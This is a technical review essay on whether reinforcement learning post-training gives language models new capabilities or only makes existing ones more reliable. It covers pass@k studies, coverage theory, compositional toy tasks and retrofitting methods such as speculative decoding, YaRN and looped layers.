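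Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. GRPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues analyse, reinforces responses that score above their group's average. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time. The average score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Sound solutions score 0.63 above this on average and faulty ones 0.07 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This only works if the model already writes some sound solutions. The argument therefore explains how existing reasoning becomes more reliable, which is compatible with sharpening.

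### Reinforcement learning early in pre-training

Most trained models go through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so either stage could reduce the variety of their solutions. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two stages in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then ran reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, starting from each copy.

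After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the pass@1 of the usual sequence, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had never been trained on worked solutions. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, pass@1 kept rising but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning only refined them.

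This explanation does not fit all the evidence. In Yue and colleagues' maths tests, reinforcement learning also began directly from base models, and those base models still overtook the trained versions at large k. However, Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the earlier reversals appeared beyond that point. The starting models also differed. A model at 2% accuracy has far more room to improve than a finished Qwen2.5 model, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems and solutions.

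The results also varied with the random starting conditions and the difficulty of the task. Some runs from copies trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main results show the successful ones. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than the two-stage sequence. A model with 4 billion weights scored higher overall but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training increased the gain much more, but the owner of a finished model cannot make that change without retraining it.

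### A small replication

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the same kind of test for about three dollars. The test used 30 maths problems to compare Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original had failed. Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of this result.

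Verma notes that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt finds a solution within 64 attempts only 47% of the time. Verma also notes that the conclusion applies only to the training method used, since the study did not test a long, varied programme like ProRL's.

The starting model also had a built-in mode for long reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model. Training lowered its AIME score in that mode from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a version trained with LoRA, which updates far fewer parameters, scored 46.7%. The lost problem may therefore be due more to how this run updated the weights than to reinforcement learning in general.

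### Agents, puzzles and factual recall

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more if they could act, see the result and act again. Two later studies support this. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The result held for three training algorithms and several models with 4 to 8 billion weights, on tasks that included programming and finding a path across a grid.

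*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts on questions from HotpotQA, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. Training clearly extended what the agent could solve in one of three categories of question, extended it slightly in another and did not extend it in the third. An agent's early actions determine what information it receives later, so a small improvement in those actions could let it find answers it previously could not. The study did not vary the sampling temperature, and lists doing so among the most important checks still to run.

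How a problem is presented to a model also affects its performance after reinforcement learning. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained one version of Qwen3-4B on puzzles with the full list of its earlier moves and another with only the current position. The version given the full list solved 2.5% of the puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and 0.2% in Futoshiki, a number puzzle. The version given only the current position solved 76.1% and 75.0%. These figures compare two kinds of training, not a trained model with its base, but they show that a low score after ordinary reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the model's limit.

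For factual questions, the evidence suggests something more like sharpening. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on three sets of questions with up to 256 attempts. The trained models had a large lead up to 64 attempts, but it shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly makes stored facts easier to recall and adds few new ones.

### What repeated attempts cannot show

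No number of failures proves that a model's chance of success is zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so every response of finite length has some chance of appearing. If a model fails n times in a row, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success is below about 3/n. That limit is 4.6% after 64 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. A model with a one-in-a-million chance would probably fail all 16,384 attempts in the longest of these tests, just like a model that could never succeed.

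A model is also more likely to succeed by guessing when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Models don't guess evenly, but base models try a wider range of answers than trained ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the entropy of the final answers to maths problems fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after ProRL training, so the trained model made fewer different guesses in the same number of attempts. Guessing cannot explain all the reversals, because they also occur in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

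The word "sharpening" can also make a large improvement sound minor, because the original model may have produced correct solutions too rarely to be useful in practice. If training raises the chance of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two, the expected number of attempts falls from a million to two, or from 10 billion tokens to 20,000 at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Using the original model would also require a reliable checker to pick out the correct solution, and many tasks don't have one.

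The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion weights, and none is a leading model of 2026. Such comparisons require access to a model before and after reinforcement learning, and companies that keep their weights private rarely offer the earlier version. Bansal and colleagues, whose own models had at most 4 billion weights, call testing frontier models essential future work.

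## Theory and constructed tasks on what post-training can reach

Researchers who compare released models rarely know what the base model learned in pre-training, or exactly how small its chance of success was. Theorists assume the starting probabilities instead, while other researchers build artificial tasks and control what they teach the model about them. Both groups largely agree that reinforcement learning requires the model to find some correct solutions by itself, but these can be solutions to easier problems than the ones it eventually solves.

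### Rewards that are all equal

In its simplest version, GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of these experiments, weights the update for answer i by

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the group's average reward. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.06. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

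With a success rate of 5% per attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 56% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%, and a group would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Larger groups only partly solve the problem, because the learning signal is also weak when success is rare. Suppose a single number θ sets the log-odds of success. The slope of the success rate p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. An algorithm that follows this slope exactly would start about 250 times more slowly on the rarer solution. The usual version of GRPO offsets part of this by dividing each sample's weight by the spread of the rewards, but it still learns nothing from a group without a success.

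These calculations treat each problem separately. But a model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves could raise its chance of solving problems it has never solved.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a precise measure of how well a model's starting probabilities prepare it for post-training. Let π be a source of good responses and π̂ the model. Their coverage profile is

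Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt and y a response drawn from π. It is the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does, so a low value is better. If the source writes a certain proof 20% of the time and the model writes it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 200. The model then misses the proof at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000.

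This measure is mainly used for best-of-N with a checker that picks the best response. Chen and colleagues prove that, with about N samples, this method falls short of the source's success rate by roughly Cov_N, up to constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For GRPO and similar training, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

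A base model's average prediction error is a poor guide to its coverage. If the model never writes 1% of the good responses, the average of log(π/π̂) is infinite, yet best-of-N loses only that 1%. On a graph path-finding task, the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest average was not the best one for repeated sampling.

The theory assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the training distribution exactly, and that this distribution contains good responses to the task often enough. Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary text because the true probability of each response is unknown, so researchers use pass@k as a substitute.

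### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove results about reinforcement learning itself, but for a much simpler model whose internal representations are fixed, so that only the last layer learns. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made of N tokens with k options for each. They assume that some setting of the last layer scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin of at least γ, provided the earlier tokens are correct. They also assume that the checker never makes mistakes.

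If the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of α, the number of reward queries needed to raise it to 1 − ε is about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. A reward query is one answer sent to the checker. This is manageable when α is 1%. But a model that guesses at random has α = 1/kᴺ, and the first term becomes kᴺ. For a response of 20 tokens with ten options each, that is 10²⁰ queries.

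The error rate across all prompts depends on the prompts the base model handles worst. If the model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least 1% on 95% of prompts and does no better than chance on the rest, reinforcement learning can bring the error down to about 5% with fairly few queries. Going well below 5% can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same base model and the same rewards can do much better.

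If the checker tests after every token whether the response is correct so far, the worst case falls from about kᴺ to about N × k queries, or 200 in the example, before the same adjustment for the margin. The base model then only has to give the next correct token a reasonable probability when the earlier ones are right, instead of producing a whole correct response. Checking four missing digits one at a time saves many attempts for the same reason.

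A simulation's results matched the theory. Responses were 128 tokens long, with 32 options for each token. The base model gave the correct response a likelihood below one in a trillion for four of the 32 groups of prompts. After 4,000 training steps with rewards for the final answer, the likelihood was still at zero for all four groups. With rewards for each step of the response, their average likelihood rose.

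The barrier differs from the limit set by the data-processing inequality because a reward is an outside signal that carries information about the answer. That information arrives too slowly to be useful. The exponential figure describes the hardest tasks that fit the assumptions, not typical ones. Real problems often have many correct solutions, and real training changes a model's internal representations as well as its last layer.

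Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500. Post-training raised the success rate across most of the difficulty range, but neither version solved any of the hardest problems. This only weakly supports the barrier, because they sampled just 64 answers per problem, too few to rule out occasional successes.

### Eliciting a capability and creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, May 2026) proposes a definition based on what a model can reach in practice. A model's "accessible support" is the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget, which limits sampling, search, training and how far the model may move from its starting point. Under this definition, post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this set more reliable, and creates one if it brings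 new behaviour into the set.

Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The best possible result of such training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability for response y, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for correct answers only, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A solution that starts at 0.1% rises to 96%. One that starts at one in a billion rises only to 0.002%. A weaker penalty would allow a larger increase, but the algorithm still has to sample the solution before it can reward it.

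Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, the base model already produces the behaviour regularly. In the second, it produces the behaviour rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find it. Post-training elicits the behaviour in both cases. In the third, success requires a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can make the behaviour reachable, which counts as creation. In the fourth, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability, and only new information or a different learning process can help.

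The definition does not depend on the training method. Fine-tuning can create a capability if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one the model already has. Some researchers object that reinforcement learning clearly discovers strategies no human demonstrated. Li and Liu accept this but attribute the discovery to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies the rewards.

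The main weakness is that whether training created a capability or elicited it depends on the budget of attempts. A rise from one success in a million attempts to one in two counts as creation if the budget is 1,000 attempts, but as elicitation if it is ten million. Li and Liu accept this dependence and offer no single way to measure accessible support. A claim that training created a capability is therefore testable only if the researchers state the budget.

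### Learning to combine two functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them names, such as func_16, that don't reveal what the functions do. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another reverses the string. Applying the first and then the second turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "saehit".

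The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's definition and had it work out the output for many strings. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so it had to memorise what each function did. They then ran reinforcement learning with only the function names in the prompt and a reward for the correct final string. The training problems combined functions from one part of the list, and the test problems used the other part.

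Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of two stayed below 25%, and on three or more it was close to zero. When training included combinations of two but nothing longer, accuracy on combinations of three rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%.

On hard problems, the benefit also grew with the number of attempts. On combinations of five functions, the trained model led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with around 1,000. On one or two functions, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as in most of the large-k comparisons on maths. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those comparisons found little new skill because the base models could already solve most of the test problems. By Li and Liu's definition, the result on five functions is at least partly creation for anyone who can make 1,000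 attempts.

Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same problems. Fine-tuning reached 15% on combinations of two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's failures on three functions came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. Reinforcement learning eliminated this error, and most remaining failures were mistakes within a single function. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, while fine-tuning on correct answers never uses the wrong ones.

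The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but none on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had practised the string combinations but never learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

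These results are compatible with the theory of coverage. The starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so the algorithm had successes to reward. Learning from those successes then raised the model's chances of solving longer problems.

Other constructed tasks give similar results. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pre-trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers instead improved performance early, but the gains then levelled off. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles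 with more numbers and new arrangements of operations, though some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult throughout training.

### When combining skills fails

In several experiments, models showed little or no ability to combine skills after reinforcement learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate maths skills after training but usually failed problems that required two of them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training problems, which never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

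This explanation does not cover the results of Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman in *Select and Improve* (2026). They taught a 1.5-billion-weight model an unusual arithmetic in which symbols replaced the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards from the start or backwards from the end.

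| Methods in the worked examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both methods quickly learned which one suited each problem, but the models that started with only one never learned the other. The model that started with only the backwards method improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on finding the starting number but stayed at about 12% on the other type of problem.

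Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained models on problems that chained together three to five smaller ones. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier worked examples had included chains of two. Without such examples, it did not help at all, even though the training now rewarded combinations and the model could solve the parts. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

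### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how often the starting model produces a complete correct solution within the available number of attempts and how reliably it carries out each step. Qu classes a task as amplification if the model can already do both, since training then only has to make correct solutions more common. A task is composition-limited if the model can do the steps but almost never combines them into a correct solution, and acquisition-limited if it cannot do some of the steps.

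Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 58214 into 82145, and G then turns that into 12145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training and then ran the same reinforcement learning on each version. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

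| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 worked combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 worked combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 worked combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
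| F and G, then 300 worked combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After training on F and G alone, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left both Qwen models at zero. With 100 worked examples of the operations combined, Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.4% before reinforcement learning and 45.2% after it. Its pass@64 also rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning did more than make frequent solutions more reliable.

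Gemma looks like an exception because it improved from a measured success rate of zero to 47.6% without any worked combinations, but it could already solve a few problems before reinforcement learning began. Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each would find no success 64% of the time. The test was therefore too small to detect the rare successes that were enough to start the learning.

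This probably explains the conflict between the earlier experiments. Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations of two functions, which their starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts, which their model, having no experience of chains, may never have solved. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the second model chains of two during reinforcement learning.

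Qu's results are stronger evidence for the importance of complete solutions than for the importance of separate skills. The models trained on F and 300 combinations scored between 0% and 1% when asked to perform G alone, but they used G correctly in some longer solutions. A test of isolated skills can therefore miss a skill that a model has. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the separate steps improves predictions once the rate of complete solutions is known.

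### Extra training before reinforcement learning

Worked combinations helped Qu's models because they produced the first successes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this kind of preparation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained their own models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths word problems that each required two to ten arithmetic operations. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

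Reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths raised pass@1 on problems within the original range but never raised pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. It rose both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not reliably raise it. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

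They then added a stage called mid-training between pre-training and reinforcement learning, in which the model continued to predict the next token, but on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. With total computation fixed, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked best on those with 15 to 20.

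Mid-training starts from existing weights, so the owner of a finished base model can add it without retraining, but it requires worked solutions from outside the model.

Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from a second setting, which used the same kinds of calculation but described, for example, a school instead of a zoo. When simple two-operation problems from the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. When they made up 1%, the model could learn even 20-operation problems there. The study did not test whether adding the same simple problems after pre-training would work as well, though Qu's few hundred examples suggest that a small amount of later training can sometimes be enough.

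Rewarding individual steps also helped, as the theory of the base-model barrier would predict, but only modestly, raising pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These models already had some successes to learn from, so the experiment did not test the extreme case in which step rewards should matter most.

### From toy tasks to large models

The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion weights, and most have fewer than 2 billion. The toy tasks also have clearly separate skills and a program that checks every answer. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can have many valid structures, and it is often unclear which skills it combines. Yuan and colleagues list tests on real mathematics, programming and science as future work.

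The exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large models. Six solved problems out of 2,000 were enough for Gemma on a task with two operations, and a share of 1% was enough for a model with 100 million weights trained only on arithmetic. Pre-training exposes a large model to far more skills and combinations, so it may start with some chance of success on many tasks that look new. But its tasks can require much longer solutions, which makes complete success rarer.

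The need for some successes should carry over better, because it follows from how the algorithm uses rewards, not from model size. Some evidence suggests that preparation also helps ordinary language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Llama models, which usually gain less from reinforcement learning than Qwen models, reached comparable results after extra training on structured reasoning.

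Qu proposes testing a model on real tasks before spending money on reinforcement learning. The tester gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. If the model never solves a problem alone but usually finishes it after being given three steps, it probably struggles to plan the solution or link the steps, and a few worked examples may be enough to prepare it. If it still fails when given most of the solution, it probably lacks a skill needed for the remaining steps. Qu's experiments cover only the toy task.

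## Engineering experiments that fit new designs to trained weights

Reinforcement learning changes only a model's weights, but engineers can also change a trained model's architecture. They add or replace parts, or run some layers more than once, and then usually train the model briefly so that the old and new parts work together. Many of these changes only make the model faster, but a few let it solve problems it used to fail or read longer texts. Other advances, such as better optimisers, take effect only during training, so a finished model gains little from them.

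### Faster output from the same model

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's computing power sits idle. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this idle power. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

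Let p(x) be the large model's probability for a guessed token x, and q(x) the draft model's. The software accepts the guess with probability min{1, p(x)/q(x)}. If it rejects a guess, it discards the later guesses and draws a replacement token x with probability proportional to max{0, p(x) − q(x)}.

Suppose the large model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the software keeps three quarters of these proposals, or 60% of the total. It replaces the rejected 20% with "dog", the only word the draft model underrated. Adding the draft model's own 20% brings "dog" to 40%. The output has exactly the large model's probabilities, however bad the draft model is. Unlike power sampling, speculative decoding changes how quickly a frozen model answers without changing which answers it tends to give.

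If the software accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, one pass over g guesses produces an average of

(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 3.7 tokens per pass instead of one. The total arithmetic rises by about 63%, because the large model also evaluates guesses that the software then rejects. Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, two to three times as fast. They used existing small models as drafts and did not retrain the large one.

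A draft model trained for the purpose can do better. In *DFlash*, Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) built one that writes a whole block of tokens at once, guided by the large model's internal representations. They trained it on about 800,000 samples with answers written by the large model, whose weights stayed frozen. Two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights ran on average 4.9 times as fast when they always chose the most likely token, and 4.1 times as fast at temperature 1.

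The speed-up depends on how much computing power is idle. On MATH-500, the larger model's speed-up fell from 5.1 times with a single request to 2.8 times with 32 simultaneous requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.9 to 3.0 times for a large released model with a newer version of the same kind of draft model. On a consumer computer, *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) measured a speed-up of 1.61 times at best, and three plausible setups ran slower than ordinary decoding. In one, the draft model's software took longer to produce a guess than the large model took to write a token.

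*TVP* (2026), a paper on training draft models, describes its work as adding no new capabilities. Speed can still improve accuracy under a deadline, since a model that runs three times as fast can write three times as many answers for a majority vote. But the slower model would reach the same accuracy with three times as long.

Replacing attention reduces computation in a different way. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Some replacement layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) cites a 2021 method by Kasai and colleagues that swaps such layers into a trained model and then fine-tunes it.

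This conversion can change the model's answers because a fixed-size summary is a form of lossy compression. A million-bit summary can store at most about 30,000 random ten-digit numbers, however many the prompt contains. The original attention layers keep a record of every token in the window, so replacing them risks losing exact details from long prompts, even if fine-tuning restores performance on short ones.

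Chen and colleagues also mention two conversions of ordinary models into diffusion models, which fill in several tokens at once. The converted models kept their quality on specific tasks, but diffusion language models still generally perform worse than the best ordinary ones. In DFlash, the diffusion model only makes guesses, so its weaknesses cannot affect the final text.

### Longer context windows

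A model's context window is the longest text it can handle at once. Many models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the token's internal representation. The angle is proportional to the position, and each pair turns at its own speed. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles indicates how far apart they are. Fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, and slow pairs help with longer distances.

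The slowest pairs never complete a turn during training. A pair that needs 40,000 tokens for a full turn completes only about a tenth of a turn in Llama 2's 4,096-token window. In a window 32 times as long, it would turn more than three times and pass through angles that did not occur in training. Slowing all pairs equally keeps the angles within the range used in training, but makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. Models fine-tuned this way began to degrade when their windows grew more than about eightfold.

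Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, slowed only the pairs that needed it. If θ is a pair's original speed and s is the factor by which the window grows, the new speed is

θ′ = (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ.

For Llama models, γ is 0 for pairs that turn less than once in the original window and 1 for pairs that turn more than 32 times, and it rises steadily in between. The example pair slows down by a factor of 32, so it again covers a tenth of a turn, while the fastest pairs keep their speed. YaRN also multiplies the scores that determine which tokens receive attention, by about 1.8 at s = 32, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

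Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights for 400 steps at s = 16, then another 200 at s = 32. The two stages covered about 2.5 billion tokens, which the researchers describe as less than about 0.1% of the original pre-training data. The final models handled 128,000 tokens, although the training texts were 64,000 tokens long. A variant that adjusts s to the length of each text more than doubled the context window without fine-tuning.

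Developers of later models kept using the method. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment about algorithmic progress, lists it among the techniques used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, three leading open models at the time. The comment cites an extension of the context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 fine-tuning steps.

More recently, Chen and colleagues adapted a draft model for Qwen3.5-27B to long texts with a small amount of fine-tuning. On long prompts from HotpotQA, the draft model originally averaged 4.9 accepted tokens per pass at 4,000 tokens but only 3.6 at 16,000. After fine-tuning on 1,600 long samples, it averaged 6.1 at 16,000. The fine-tuning made the draft model faster on long texts but did not improve the main model's understanding of them.

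A longer window gives a model a new capability by fitting more outside information into one prompt, but it adds no facts to the weights. A model with a 4,000-token window can compare the first and last chapters of a book only if a scaffold selects the right passages. With a 128,000-token window, it can read both chapters together, though it may still fail to connect them.

### Mixtures of experts and repeated layers

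A mixture of experts gives some layers several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have many more weights without a matching increase in computation. Sparse upcycling builds such a model from an ordinary one by copying a layer's existing block into every expert, adding an untrained router and continuing pre-training.

Because all the experts begin as copies, the converted model starts with the same knowledge as the original. The new weights become useful only when further training makes the experts differ. Upcycling therefore creates room for more facts and skills, but the model has to learn them from additional text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use published estimates to conclude that mixtures of experts reduce training compute by about half, for models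 that have this design from the start.

Another conversion gives a model more computation per token without more weights. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, applied it to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 layers. They kept the first four layers, removed the next six, and turned the following eight into a loop that can run any number of times. The last four layers then produce the output. In symbols, each pass through the loop computes

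sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),

where e is the output of the first four layers, R is the loop and s₀ is random noise. Supplying e again on every pass keeps the loop tied to the text. A trained model can tolerate this surgery because each layer adds a small update to a shared representation, so one layer can usually read another's output.

The loop would not work well without more training. McLeish and colleagues varied the number of passes at random and slowly raised the average, which saved computation early on. They first trained the converted model on 26 billion tokens of general web text to repair the damage from removing layers. They then trained it on another 26 billion tokens of general text mixed with general and mathematical question-and-answer data. Together, this was about 1.7% of TinyLlama's original 3 trillion tokens, although each token took more computation because of the loop. For comparison,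 they trained the unconverted model on the same data.

| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 36.5% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 12.8% |
| Converted, 1 pass | 31.6% | 36.2% | 26.5% | 9.7% |
| Converted, 32 passes | 37.7% | 44.8% | 51.2% | 14.2% |
| Converted without the repair stage, 32 passes | 32.7% | 39.4% | 52.0% | 14.5% |

The converted model gained six points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MMLU, which depends more on stored facts. This would be expected if the loop helps the model work out answers but cannot restore missing knowledge. The gain on MATH is less certain, because an unconverted model trained only on the second half of the data scored 14.4%. Skipping the repair stage hurt performance in science and general knowledge but not in mathematics.

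But running the looped model with 32 passes takes about 12 times the computation, because each token goes through 264 layers instead of 22. In other runs on mathematical text alone, McLeish and colleagues compared models at equal training compute, and the unconverted models levelled off while the looped ones kept improving. All the tests used models of about a billion weights, and the researchers call for tests on larger models.

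The new design benefited greatly from starting with the old weights. McLeish and colleagues trained one looped model from the weights of Llama-3.2-1B and another from random weights, on about 120 billion tokens each. Extending the two error curves suggests that the model started from random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

Shapiro fitted a loop to an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and froze all its original weights. The added parts had 6 million weights, about 1% of the total. The model had to follow a chain of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" for a given number of steps. During training, Shapiro first graded the model's state after every pass and later only the final answer, but the loop kept performing one step per pass. Its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 84.0% for a version in which Shapiro trained 180 million weights.

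Shapiro also fine-tuned an unlooped copy of the model to write out each step as text. On chains longer than ten steps, this copy solved 2.5% of the problems, while a looped model solved 53%. However, the skill was narrow, and the looped models barely transferred it to differently worded problems without more training. When Shapiro tried to add the reverse task, which a model could learn by itself, every attempt either failed to teach it or damaged existing abilities. The experiment shows that a small addition to frozen weights can teach a model a new procedure, but not yet that it can teach general reasoning.

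### Repairing a compressed model

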